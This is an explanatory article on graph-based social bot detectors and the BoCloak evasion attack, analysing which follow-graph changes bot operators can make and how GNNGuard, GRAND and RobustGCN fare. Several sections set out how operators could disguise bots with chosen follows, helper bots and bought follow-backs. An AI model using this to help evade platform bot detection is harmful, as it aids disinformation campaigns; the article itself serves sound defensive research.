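# Defending graph-based bot detectors against disguised neighbourhoods: cloak detectors and adversarial training with feasible changes

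## How graph-based bot detectors work and why a few links can mislead them

A social bot is a social network account run by a program. Operators deploy bots in bulk to inflate follower counts, spread false stories and interfere in elections, and researchers have spent more than a decade building software to find them. Early detectors assessed each account separately, using its age, how often it posted and the words it used. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) report in *TwiBot-22* that operators responded by tampering with the features detectors measured and by diluting malicious posts with text stolen from real users.

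Researchers then turned to the links between accounts because an operator has little control over where a fake account sits in the network. The operator writes the account's profile and posts, but other people decide whether to accept a connection, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) explain in their survey, *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*. Many recent detectors therefore use a graph neural network (GNN), a model that classifies an account from its own features and those of the accounts linked to it. When Feng and colleagues compared 35 detectors, the five best on their largest dataset all used the graph.

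Relying on neighbours gives bot operators another way to evade detection, though. An operator who cannot make an account look human can try to make its neighbourhood look human, and can choose some of those neighbours because following somebody on Twitter (now X) normally needs no consent. Mukherjee, Alom and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *BoCloak* and suggested two defences. A "cloak" is a neighbourhood that makes a bot look human, and a cloak detector would look for one by comparing an account's neighbourhood with reference profiles of known humans and known bots. Adversarial training would train the detector on altered examples that keep their true labels, using only changes that an operator could really make. They tested neither defence, so the case for both rests on how detectors work and how related methods have performed.

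### From the follow graph to a prediction

A graph-based bot detector takes a directed graph as input. Each account is a node, and each follow is an edge. If Alice follows Bob, an edge runs from Alice to Bob, and none runs back unless Bob follows her too. Each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the account.

BotRGCN is a useful example because researchers still test against it five years after its release. Mukherjee and colleagues attack it, and *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (May 2026), a study of simulated botnets, includes it among its test detectors. In *BotRGCN*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) build each account's feature vector from four sources. The first two are the account's description and its tweets, which RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, turns into numbers. The third is a set of counts, such as followers, likes and days active, and the fourth is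 a set of eleven yes-or-no settings, such as whether the account is verified or still has the default profile image. When they removed each source in turn, they found that the yes-or-no settings mattered most.

So far this is an ordinary classifier. The graph enters through the *k-hop neighbourhood*, which is the set of all accounts reachable from an account in at most k links. One hop covers the accounts that it follows or that follow it; two hops add the neighbours of those neighbours. *Message passing* is the step that mixes the neighbours' features into the account's own vector. One layer of BotRGCN does it like this:

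$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \Theta_{\text{self}}\,x_i^{(l)} + \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|} \sum_{j \in N_r(i)} \Theta_r\,x_j^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of account $i$ after $l$ layers, $N_r(i)$ is the set of its neighbours under relation $r$, and $|N_r(i)|$ is their number. The matrices $\Theta$ hold weights learned in training. Each layer transforms the account's own vector and those of its neighbours, averages the transformed neighbour vectors within each relation, and adds the results. A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors, so information travels two hops. BotRGCN uses only two layers because they gave good results with little training computation. A final classifier turns the finished vector into probabilities of "bot" and "human".

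BotRGCN differs from a plain graph network in its sum over $r$. $R$ contains two relations, "following" and "follower", each with its own average and matrix. A network that ignored direction would treat an account that follows a thousand people like one followed by the same thousand. Keeping the directions separate seems to help. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), which introduced a related detector called RGT, found that a graph with both kinds of edge beat every reduced version.

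In their benchmark, Feng and colleagues tested BotRGCN with and without its graph component. Removing the component lowered F1 from 87.3 to 83.8 out of 100 on TwiBot-20, an older Twitter dataset, and from 57.5 to 41.2 on the larger TwiBot-22. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) and recall (the share of bots that the detector flags). The links improve detection on both datasets, and the detector depends on them heavily on TwiBot-22, so it matters who controls them.

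### Why two links can be enough

A toy detector shows the weakness. It scores an account as half the account's own value plus half the mean of its neighbours' values, and calls anything above 0.5 a bot. An account with an own value of 0.6 and a single neighbour at 0.9 scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, well above the threshold. If it gains two neighbours at 0.1, its own value stays at 0.6, but the neighbour mean drops to about 0.37 and the score to about 0.48, so the detector calls it human.

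If the same account has twenty neighbours at 0.9, the same two additions lower the mean only to about 0.83, and the score stays at about 0.71. Getting this account under the threshold would take 34 additions. In this toy example, the number needed rises in proportion to the number of neighbours the account already has.

The same arithmetic sits inside BotRGCN. If an account has $n$ neighbours under some relation, with mean vector $\bar{x}$, then one more neighbour with vector $x_{\text{new}}$ moves that relation's term in the first layer by

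$$\frac{1}{n+1}\,\Theta_r\,(x_{\text{new}} - \bar{x})$$

The new neighbour gets half the weight when $n = 1$ and a hundredth when $n = 99$. This dilution factor carries over to a trained detector, but the toy example's thresholds do not, because whether the shift moves the account across the decision boundary depends on the learned weights and the second layer.

When the relations are split, each has its own average, so an account can have many neighbours to dilute a new link under one relation and none under another. For example, a bot that follows two hundred accounts but has no followers has an empty "follower" term, and its first follower alone determines that term.

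Mukherjee and colleagues report a pattern in TwiBot-22 that fits this. The bots that BotRGCN mistakes for humans are more likely than other bots to have links with humans, especially human followers. They also write that a single human follower can mislead the detector in 81.50% of cases, but the figure doesn't show that the follower causes the mistake. It comes from counting links that bots in the dataset already had, not from adding followers and testing the detector again. A bot that real people follow probably also has a more convincing profile, so either the follower or the profile could explain the mistake.

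Averaging can make bots harder to detect even without an attacker. Jiebin, Xian and colleagues (2025) describe two problems in *Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Network for Social Bot Detection*. First, deep graph networks suffer from over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging blends the vectors of bots and humans until they look alike. Second, most links in social graphs join humans to other humans or to bots, and few join bots to each other, so a typical bot's averaged vector already contains a good deal of human signal. Their detector uses gates to filter incoming messages and adds synthetic bots to the training graph. They report that it beats leading alternatives on three benchmarks where humans heavily outnumber bots.

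### Evasion and poisoning

Adding links to fool a trained detector is *evasion*, which changes the input but not the model. In *poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong rule. Mukherjee and colleagues study evasion, not poisoning, and also exclude attacks meant to degrade the detector's overall performance.

Evasion is the easier of the two to measure. If $f(G, v)$ is the detector's verdict on account $v$ in graph $G$, and $G'$ is the graph after the change, the attack succeeds when $f(G, v)$ is "bot" and $f(G', v)$ is "human". The flip rate is the share of targets for which the attack succeeds. Mukherjee and colleagues sample fifty bots that the detector classifies correctly and restore the original graph before each new target, so that changes made for one bot cannot help the next.

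The set-up makes two simplifications. First, the tests hold every account's feature vector fixed. BotRGCN uses follower and following counts as features, so on a real platform one or two new links would also change the account's own features slightly. Second, the model is frozen. A platform that retrains on recent data may include bots that evaded detection and were labelled "human", which would accidentally poison the training data.

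### Three datasets, and what each can stand for

Mukherjee and colleagues run their tests on Cresci-2015, TwiBot-22 and BotSim-24. The figures below are theirs, except the percentages, which are calculated from those figures. "Clean" means before any attack.

| | Cresci-2015 | TwiBot-22 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,301 | 1,000,000 | 2,907 |
| Bots | 3,351 (63%) | 139,943 (14%) | 1,000 (34%) |
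| Average degree, bots | 0.22 | 3.56 | 19.23 |
| Average degree, humans | 5.18 | 7.00 | 59.12 |
| Clean F1 of BotRGCN | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

An account's degree is the number of links it has. These average degrees are best read as orders of magnitude, since they do not follow from the edge totals that Mukherjee and colleagues list beside them. For TwiBot-22 they list 170 million edges, but Feng and colleagues count 14 kinds of relation in that number, including who posted which tweet and which tweet contains which hashtag, so the total doesn't show how many accounts a bot is linked to.

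**Cresci-2015** comes from *Fame for sale*, by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015). Its bots are fake followers, accounts created to inflate somebody's follower count, and the comparison group is verified humans. The bots' average degree of 0.22 means that at least 78% of them have no links in the graph. Since these accounts were made to follow others, the accounts they followed probably lie outside the sample. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe this as a general problem, because the way researchers pick accounts to label tends to leave them far apart in the network, and the graph between them then provides little information.

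By the dilution argument, a bot with no recorded neighbours is the easiest to move. If its neighbours are missing only because of sampling, a robustness test will exaggerate how exposed the bot would be on the platform itself. Cresci-2015 can represent the crude purchased followers of the early 2010s, but not bots with full neighbourhoods or bots whose posts come from a language model.

**TwiBot-22** is closer to a real network. Feng and colleagues started from the account of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and expanded outwards along follow links, choosing dissimilar accounts. The dataset is large and varied, with bots in the minority. It is also more than four years old and predates both ChatGPT and Twitter's change of name to X.

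TwiBot-22's labels also need careful interpretation, because experts labelled only 1,000 accounts. For the rest, Feng and colleagues combined eight hand-written rules with the predictions of seven trained models, cleaned up the result statistically and trained a final classifier on it. On a held-out fifth of the expert labels, about 200 accounts, the resulting labels were right 90.5% of the time. Three of the seven models were graph neural networks, one of them of the same type as BotRGCN. A detector's score on TwiBot-22 therefore partly measures how well it agrees with similar models.

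**BotSim-24** is a simulation in which language models operate bots that post and comment in an environment that also contains real human accounts (*BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers did not collect bots in the wild because, they argue, people can no longer label them reliably, and releasing disguised bots onto a real network to get reliable labels would raise ethical problems. Simulation solves the labelling problem completely, but every bot behaves and forms links as one research team thought a bot would. The average degree of 19.23 therefore reflects the simulation's design and is not evidence about real botnets.

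Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text from ChatGPT. The accounts formed a dense cluster and largely replied to and retweeted one another. This counts in favour of BotSim-24, because it shows that well-connected bots run by language models exist. But the botnet was detectable because its accounts coordinated, and BotSim-24 poses a different problem because its simulated bots mingle with humans.

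### What the clean scores allow

The gap between 0.58 and the two scores near 1 has more to do with the datasets than with BotRGCN. Mukherjee and colleagues ran five graph detectors, and all five scored between 0.42 and 0.58 on TwiBot-22, between 0.93 and 0.98 on Cresci-2015, and between 0.90 and 0.96 on BotSim-24.

The high scores deserve some suspicion. On Cresci-2015 a detector barely needs the graph, because in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, RoBERTa reached 97.0% accuracy from text alone, against 96.5% for BotRGCN. The 0.96 on BotSim-24 is surprising because Qiao and colleagues, whose dataset it is, found that methods which do well on older datasets do worse on it. One possible reason for the high score is that Mukherjee and colleagues train and test within BotSim-24, so the test bots come from the same simulator as the training bots. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* uses a harder test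 by training its detectors on TwiBot-22 and testing them on BotSim-24 and other simulated botnets. That is closer to a platform's situation, where the next botnet comes from a new operator.

The low score on TwiBot-22 reflects a different problem, which the flip rate does not measure. An F1 of 0.58 does not determine recall, but if precision and recall were equal, the detector would miss 42 of every 100 bots even without an attack. The flip rate excludes these 42 because only correctly classified bots can be targets. An attack that flipped half of the other 58 would cause the detector to miss another 29, fewer than it was already missing. A defence that reduced the flip rate to zero would still leave the 42 undetected.

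It is also unclear how many of the flips are errors. According to the expert check, about one in ten labels in TwiBot-22 is wrong, and only 14% of the accounts are labelled "bot". The check does not show how the wrong labels divide between the two classes, but if even a modest share of them belong to people mislabelled as bots, a noticeable number of the accounts labelled "bot" are real people. When an attack flips one of those accounts to "human", the detector's new answer is correct.

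## Which changes to the graph a bot operator can make

A flip rate depends on which changes the test allows. The detector looks weaker than it is if the test includes changes that no operator could make, and safer than it is if the test excludes changes that operators routinely make. Likewise, adversarial training on impossible changes teaches a detector to resist attacks that nobody will make.

### The usual limit and the feasible set

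Attacks on graph neural networks usually come with a limit on how many changes the attacker makes, but not on which ones. Mukherjee and colleagues write that limit as

$$\sum_{u,v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| + \|X-X'\|_0 \le \Delta$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 in row $u$, column $v$ if account $u$ follows account $v$ and a 0 if not, and $A'$ is the same matrix after the attack. The first term counts the links added or removed. The second counts the changed entries in $X$, which holds the accounts' feature vectors, and $\Delta$ is the budget. A bot following a celebrity, a celebrity following the bot, and one stranger unfollowing another each use one unit of the budget, but an operator can bring about only the first of these at will.

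Mukherjee and colleagues replace this limit with a *feasible set*, the collection of changes that an operator could really make:

$$\mathcal{F}(B)=\{\Delta E:\ |\Delta E|\le B,\ \ \Delta E \text{ incident to } v_t,\ \ \Psi(\Delta E)\le 0\}$$

$\Delta E$ is the set of links that the attack changes, and $v_t$ is the operator's account. "Incident to" means every changed link starts or ends at that account. $B$ is the edge budget, which the paper sets to 1, 3 or 5. $\Psi$ stands for the plausibility rules, and a value above zero means the change breaks one of them. The paper describes these rules in words, as covering the direction and timing of links.

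TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, so about a trillion follows are possible. The incidence rule leaves only the two million or so that start or end at a given account. The direction rule then excludes new follows from the dataset's 860,057 humans, which leaves about 1.14 million. It removes far fewer links than the incidence rule, but those links are human followers, which are especially common among the bots that BotRGCN already mistakes for humans.

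Mukherjee and colleagues also ran older attacks without the plausibility rules, but still let them change only links around the target. These attacks lost most of their success once the rules applied, so the loss is explained by the limits on direction and plausibility rather than the restriction to links around the target.

### The reason for each rule

The direction rule is based on consent. An operator can follow almost anyone, except users who protect their accounts and approve each follower, but cannot make a human follow back. The rule applies only to adding follows, because an account can remove a follower by blocking it.

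How much the rule restricts an attack depends on the detector. BotRGCN treats following and being followed as separate relations, so a bot with no followers still has an empty "follower" term after it follows a human. A detector that ignores direction treats the two links as the same, so an operator could get the effect of a human follower by following a human.

A bot operator cannot change links between other people because it has no access to their accounts. Mukherjee and colleagues also forbid changes to other accounts' features, labels and metadata. An operator can still affect a stranger's neighbourhood by having bots follow that person.

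The age rule exists because the platform, not the user, records when an account opened. An operator can write a new biography in a minute, but getting a five-year-old account means waiting five years or buying one. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose a new bot's profile and content but not its age. Their pseudocode is less strict, because one step perturbs the target's age-related features "for plausibility". That step makes sense for a simulated new account, which needs some age, but would break the rule if applied to an existing bot.

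They add a softer condition on age and degree because a crowd of old, well-connected humans following a new and obscure bot would look odd. It is a penalty:

$$\phi(i,j)=\alpha_{\deg}\,|\deg(i)-\deg(j)|+\alpha_{\text{age}}\,|\text{age}(i)-\text{age}(j)|$$

where $i$ is a neighbour of the bot, $j$ is a neighbour of the most similar human, and the two $\alpha$ values set the weights. The formula doesn't quite match its justification, since it compares the bot's neighbours with a human's neighbours and never compares the bot with its own followers. A new bot whose followers were all old and popular would incur no penalty if the human's neighbours were equally old and popular.

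The last rule restricts how often the attack can copy the same bot. The attack imitates bots that already pass as human, and if many accounts copy the same one, a platform that catches it may catch the copies too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore copy each of these bots at most three times. The counters reset once all of them have reached that cap, so the rule spreads out the copying without setting a firm limit. The rule does not belong in $\mathcal{F}(B)$, which describes changes around one account, because the risk of joint detection comes from a group of accounts.

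### Changes that the budget leaves out

The formula counts every changed link against the budget, but the pseudocode counts only added links. In one case that Mukherjee and colleagues describe in detail, the attack removed all five of the target bot's links and added four others. That makes nine changes, although the largest budget in their experiments is five. An operator could probably do all this, since unfollowing is easy, but "a budget of five" then allows five new links plus any number of deletions.

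Profile changes are a bigger concern. Mukherjee and colleagues list keeping feature vectors fixed as a limitation of their study, but their pseudocode copies the model bot's non-temporal features onto the target before adding any links. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, some classifications may have flipped because of the new profile rather than the new neighbours. An operator can copy a biography or a username, but if "non-temporal" covers everything except age, the copy could also include verified status and follower count, which an operator cannot simply set. The usual budget would at least have counted each altered feature.

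The cost of helper bots is also missing. A helper bot is another account the operator controls, which can follow the target when humans won't. In a breakdown of fifty attacks on TwiBot-22, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 85.5% of the candidate model bots had bots among their followers. After the weighting that decides which models the attack uses, the share was 95.8%. They conclude that the attack most often succeeds through follows from bots, and assume that helper bots can supply those follows.

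Each such follow uses one unit of the budget, but creating and maintaining the helper uses none. In the pseudocode, bots that already follow the model bot also follow the target, but TwiBot-22 records only that an account is a bot, not who runs it. The simulation therefore treats other operators' bots as if this operator could use them. An operator who has a large botnet or buys follows might come close to having that access, but a small operator would have to create the helpers first.

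### What other studies allow

*My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker add one new helper account with one outgoing follow, leaving the existing graph unchanged. The attack succeeds only if the detector classifies both the target and the helper as human. The helper has no followers, so the attacker doesn't need to buy any. It has at most 100 active days, compared with an average of 2,128 in TwiBot-22.

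These limits apply to one attribute at a time, so they can permit odd combinations. On TwiBot-22 a helper may have up to 40,000 statuses (Twitter's term for posts), or 400 a day over 100 days. Wang and colleagues also set the features for its description and tweets to zero, so an account with thousands of posts can have no text. Its profile may show it following up to 5,000 accounts, even though the graph gains only one link.

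Their placement rule shows a gap in $\mathcal{F}(B)$. The helper may follow either the target or one of the target's direct neighbours. If it follows a neighbour, the target's own links do not change, but a two-layer detector can still carry the helper's features to the target in two hops. $\mathcal{F}(B)$ excludes this change because it does not touch $v_t$, although the operator can make it without anyone's permission.

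*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who controls many bots and coordinates them against a group of target accounts, with separate caps on the number of generated accounts and the number of links. There are three types of bot, each with its own link budget: automated accounts with sparse profiles, "cyborg" accounts that build more connections, and "evolving" accounts that imitate real users' data. The added links run from the bots to the target accounts, so the attack doesn't depend on humans following back.

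The incidence rule becomes more accurate if it refers to all of these accounts. Let $C$ be the set of accounts that the operator controls, including the target:

$$\mathcal{F}_C(B)=\{\Delta E:\ |\Delta E|\le B,\ \ \text{every changed link has an end in } C,\ \ \Psi(\Delta E)\le 0\}$$

This version includes Wang and colleagues' indirect link and excludes follows from other operators' bots, provided $\Psi$ requires every new follow to start in $C$. It also needs a cap on the size of $C$, like the one Yang and colleagues set on generated accounts, because otherwise the operator would have unlimited helpers.

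| | Mukherjee and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts the attacker uses | The target, plus existing bots as helpers | The target and one new helper | Several types of controlled bot, with a cap on generated accounts |
| Link changes | Additions within the budget; deletions in some tests | One addition | Additions up to a cap for each bot type |
| Where links may go | To or from the target | From the helper to the target or its direct neighbour | From controlled bots to target accounts |
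| New follows from humans | Forbidden | Not used | Not used |
| What the attacker knows | The training graph and its labels, and which accounts the platform removes | The public graph, with labels to train a substitute detector | Posts, metadata, friendships and some labels |

None of the three attackers knows how the detector works, but all of them have labels. This assumption is generous to them, because an operator who infers labels from suspensions will miss every bot that the platform has missed.

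### Feasibility as malware researchers define it

Malware researchers faced the same gap between numbers and real objects. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) distinguish the feature space, the numbers a classifier receives, from the problem space, the objects themselves. An altered feature vector helps a malware author only if a working program can produce it. They set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must keep its function, it must look plausible on inspection, and the change must survive preprocessing.

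A bot operator can follow or unfollow accounts, edit profiles and create new accounts. The feasible set handles these changes fairly well, and $\Psi$ covers part of plausibility, but the feasible set does not require a bot to keep serving its purpose. A fake follower could therefore evade detection by unfollowing the customer who paid for it. Mukherjee and colleagues partly address this by imitating existing bots instead of humans, because bots are more likely to keep connections that suit a bot's purpose. But in the case they describe in detail, the attack removed all of the target's old links, and $\mathcal{F}(B)$ would allow it to remove the one link the account existed to provide. A defender could add a set of protected links that the attacker may not delete.

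A platform's detector rarely runs on the raw graph, so preprocessing affects which of an operator's changes reach it. Mukherjee and colleagues' detectors, for example, sample 256 neighbours. If a detector draws 256 at random from an account's 1,001 neighbours, a newly added neighbour has about a one-in-four chance of being included. But most bots in TwiBot-22 have too few links for sampling to protect the detector. Ignoring follows less than a month old would help more, because an operator would have to keep each helper account running for a month before its link counted.

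### When people do follow bots

The ban on human follow-backs has the most evidence against it of any of the rules, because some people do accept requests from bots. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, ran 102 bots on Facebook for eight weeks and sent friend requests to real users. In the first phase, about one in five strangers accepted. The bots then sent requests to friends of the people who had accepted, and about three in five of those friends accepted. Acceptance rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching about 80% among users who had the most in common with the bot.

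These figures don't transfer directly to follow-backs on X. A Facebook request stays pending until the user answers it, and accepting creates a link in both directions. A follow on X takes effect without a response, so the other person can ignore it. The experiment is also fifteen years old, and users may have become warier since. The effect of mutual friends seems more likely to carry over than the exact rates. If it does, each follow-back makes the next one more likely, so a human's chance of following back isn't fixed.

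The ban is still accurate for attacks that need one specific human follower, because an operator cannot count on a particular person to follow. An attack that would work with any human follower may succeed if the operator keeps trying.

Bought followers and hijacked accounts are harder to classify. A bought follower is often a bot, in which case the operator has rented a helper account and the direction rule doesn't apply. Real people may also follow for payment, and then the direction rule wrongly excludes a link that the operator can buy. Hijacked accounts are a bigger problem because they break both the direction rule and the age rule. The operator controls the account, but it has a real person's history, friends and age.

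These cases are difficult because the tests apply the direction rule to labels, so an account labelled "bot" is allowed to follow the target but one labelled "human" is not. Whether a follow is feasible actually depends on who controls the account, or whom its owner would agree to follow. The label is usually a reliable guide to this, but not for hijacked accounts, paid humans or mislabelled accounts.

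### Giving each link a price

A defender can replace the ban with a cost for each link:

$$\mathcal{F}_c(K)=\Big\{\Delta E:\ \sum_{e\in\Delta E} c(e)\le K,\ \ |\Delta E|\le B,\ \ \text{every changed link has an end in } C\Big\}$$

Here $c(e)$ is the cost of changing link $e$, and $K$ is the total the operator can spend. Setting $c(e)$ to infinity for human follow-backs restores the ban on them. The edge budget $B$ stays because the operator could otherwise change an almost unlimited number of low-cost links. Any other plausibility rules can also stay.

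Suppose that following somebody costs 1 unit and a follow from a helper costs 3. If one person in five follows back and each attempt costs 1, a human follower costs 5 on average, setting aside for now the links that the attempts themselves create. With at most two added links, the options are:

| Added links | Cost | Allowed under the ban | Allowed if $K=4$ | Allowed if $K=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
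| One outgoing follow | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two outgoing follows | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One helper follow | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One outgoing, one helper | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One human follow | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Two helper follows | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One outgoing, one human | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| One helper, one human | 8 | No | No | No |
| Two human follows | 10 | No | No | No |

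Compared with the ban, pricing can make the operator's set of options smaller or larger. With a budget of $K=4$, the operator loses the option of two helpers, which the ban permits. With $K=6$, the operator keeps every option the ban permits and gains two that include a human follower.

An average doesn't show how likely an operator is to get a follow-back, so a probability is sometimes more useful. On X, the obvious way to ask for a follow is to follow the person first, which uses an edge from the budget. With a budget of five, an operator could follow four people and keep one edge for a follow-back. If each person follows back independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one follow-back is $1-(1-p)^4$. That is 59% if one person in five follows back and 8% if one in fifty does.

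Even 8% matters to someone who runs bots in bulk. Among 1,000 bots, about 78 would gain a human follower, and a test that applies the ban omits all 78.

This approach is weak because it adds up costs link by link. A helper that costs 30 units adds 30 units to the cost of disguising a single bot, but only one unit per bot if the operator uses it for thirty. The thirty bots then share a follower, so a platform that catches the helper has a lead to all of them. A realistic cost would therefore fall as the operator shares a helper more widely and rise again with the risk of joint detection, so it would have to be set for the whole botnet rather than for each account.

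## How existing defences fare against feasible attacks

Researchers built general defences for graph neural networks years before anyone limited attacks to changes that a bot operator could make. In a February 2026 preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues added three of these defences to bot detectors and measured how often disguised bots still passed as human. The defences made little difference in most tests. This is weaker evidence against them than it appears, because the attack may have changed more than links and some of the preprint's most important figures are unreliable.

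### What each defence expects

**GNNGuard** (2020) removes links between accounts that have little in common. For each pair of linked accounts $u$ and $v$, it computes the cosine similarity of their feature vectors:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. GNNGuard drops links that score below a threshold and rescales the weights of the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so GNNGuard drops a link only if the angle between the vectors exceeds about 84 degrees. They filter each type of link separately so that BotRGCN can still distinguish "following" from "follower" links.

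GNNGuard is suited to catching attacks that connect the target to accounts unlike itself. A follow from a helper bot is harder to catch because both accounts are bots and may have similar features. GNNGuard could keep that link and drop one of the target's older links to a human instead. It also cannot restore links that an attacker has deleted.

**GRAND** (2020) trains a detector not to depend on any single account. During training it makes several copies of the graph, drops a random selection of accounts from each and spreads the remaining features along the links. The training loss has two parts:

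$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{cons}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{cons}}$ penalises predictions that differ between the copies, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Mukherjee and colleagues use five copies, a 10% chance of dropping each account and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. If a bot has four neighbours, the chance that all four drop out of a given copy is one in 10,000. GRAND therefore prepares a detector for accounts that lose a neighbour or two, whereas a cloaked bot gains neighbours chosen to mislead and may have no others left.

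**RobustGCN** (2019) represents each account as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector. The variance measures the model's uncertainty about the account, and neighbours with higher variance get less weight. Suppose the weight falls as $e^{-\gamma\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\gamma$ is 1, the value Mukherjee and colleagues chose for the method's robustness setting. A neighbour with a variance of 0.1 then keeps about 90% of its weight, and one with a variance of 2 keeps about 14%. This helps if the accounts used in an attack are unusual enough to get a high variance, but a helper bot with an ordinary profile is likely to get a low one.

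Where each defence sits in the detector also matters. GNNGuard edits the graph before BotRGCN averages any neighbours. Mukherjee and colleagues attached GRAND and RobustGCN after BotRGCN, as an extra stage that processes its output vectors. By then, BotRGCN has already mixed the added neighbours into the target's vector at full weight, and reducing their weight later does not undo this. This placement leaves the original detector intact, which makes defences easier to compare, but it is a weak test of what GRAND and RobustGCN could do if they controlled the averaging. The GRAND variants also sum neighbours where the undefended detectors average them, so the defence isn't the only difference between the two.

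### Why the older attacks collapse

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the defences on three detectors, BotRGCN, GAT and S-HGN. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and S-HGN does something similar but also takes the type of link into account. They compared their own attack, BoCloak, with random links and four older attacks, including Nettack (2018), which repeatedly picks the change that most reduces the detector's confidence in the right answer. Each run of the experiment targeted fifty bots, with a limit of one, three or five links per bot.

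The table gives flip rates for undefended detectors with a budget of one link. "Rules" are the feasibility rules, including the ban on new follows from humans.

| Dataset and detector | Nettack without rules | Nettack with rules | Random links | BoCloak with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015, GAT | 95.45% | 8.17% | 5.34% | 93.10% |
| Cresci-2015, BotRGCN | 94.67% | 4.32% | 8.67% | 99.34% |
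| TwiBot-22, GAT | 81.22% | 13.51% | 6.67% | 94.38% |
| TwiBot-22, BotRGCN | 79.77% | 9.33% | 5.12% | 86.67% |
| BotSim-24, GAT | 53.77% | 5.52% | 3.50% | 88.74% |
| BotSim-24, BotRGCN | 56.57% | 0.00% | 3.03% | 58.22% |

On Cresci-2015 with GAT, the feasibility rules cut Nettack's flip rate from 95.45% to 8.17%, but BoCloak reaches 93.10% under the same rules. Feasible changes can evidently still fool the detector, and Nettack usually fails to find them.

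In two of the six rows, Nettack does worse than random links, which shouldn't happen if it had properly searched the feasible links for the most damaging one. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the older attacks from their original code and changed only how it loads the data. Most likely, Nettack chose links as if any were allowed, and the rules then blocked its choices. A fairer comparison would use a version of Nettack that searches only feasible links. Until somebody runs one, Nettack's low flip rate is weak evidence of how safe the detectors are.

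### How much the defences help

BotRGCN gives the defences their best results. These are BoCloak's flip rates against it, taken from the preprint's detailed appendix tables:

| Dataset | Links | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 1 | 99.34% | 98.91% | 99.06% | 99.72% |
| | 3 | 99.18% | 98.47% | 99.59% | 99.01% |
| | 5 | 99.67% | 98.88% | 99.11% | 99.52% |
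| TwiBot-22 | 1 | 86.67% | 84.67% | 83.67% | 85.30% |
| | 3 | 94.50% | 86.20% | 84.67% | 87.33% |
| | 5 | 94.00% | 90.00% | 93.67% | 88.33% |
| BotSim-24 | 1 | 58.22% | 52.68% | 54.98% | 55.10% |
| | 3 | 93.33% | 66.74% | 88.63% | 64.32% |
| | 5 | 99.33% | 79.21% | 92.28% | 66.20% |

Three detectors, three datasets, three budgets and three defences give 81 comparisons between a defended detector and an undefended one. A defence lowers the flip rate by more than ten percentage points in only four of them, all for BotRGCN on BotSim-24 with GNNGuard or RobustGCN and a budget of three or five links. The largest reduction in the experiment, from 99.33% without a defence to 66.20% with RobustGCN at five links, is therefore not typical.

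Some of the smaller differences may be noise. If a result comes from three runs of fifty bots, a flip rate near 87% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the one-link differences on TwiBot-22 are too small to interpret.

The defences may work better on BotSim-24 because its bots have far more links than those in Cresci-2015. If GNNGuard drops a suspicious link, many others remain to identify the bot. Having more links could also explain why one added link flips only 58% of bots in BotSim-24 but almost all of them in Cresci-2015. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one added link flips 88.74% of BotSim-24 bots when the detector is GAT. GAT's learned weights might let one neighbour outweigh the rest. The defences hardly protect GAT either. With five added links, RobustGCN lowers the flip rate from 94.90% to 92.40%, and GNNGuard raises it slightly.

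GNNGuard's success on BotSim-24 also depends on the attack's limit on how often it can copy the same bot. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the limit and let BoCloak copy the most effective bot for every target, its five-link flip rate rose from 79.21% to 95.21% against GNNGuard and from 66.20% to 74.00% against RobustGCN. An operator might avoid such reuse because similar accounts risk being detected together, but neither defence checks for groups of similar accounts.

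### The cost when nobody attacks

Defences can also make a detector worse at ordinary bot detection. On TwiBot-22, BotRGCN's F1 without any attack falls from 0.58 to 0.56 with GRAND, 0.52 with GNNGuard and 0.51 with RobustGCN. On BotSim-24, it falls from 0.96 to between 0.90 and 0.91. Flip rates don't reflect this loss, because a defended detector that finds fewer bots leaves fewer targets for the attack.

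A short calculation combines the two effects. Let $R$ be the share of bots that the detector catches without an attack, $f$ the flip rate and $q$ the share of bots that use the attack. The detector then catches

$$R\,(1-fq)$$

of all bots. If precision and recall are equal, $R$ is the same as F1. With five links on TwiBot-22, BotRGCN catches $0.58(1-0.94q)$ without a defence and $0.51(1-0.88q)$ with RobustGCN. The defended version catches more only if $q$ is above roughly 74%. On BotSim-24 the break-even point is about 14%, because RobustGCN blocks far more of the attacks there.

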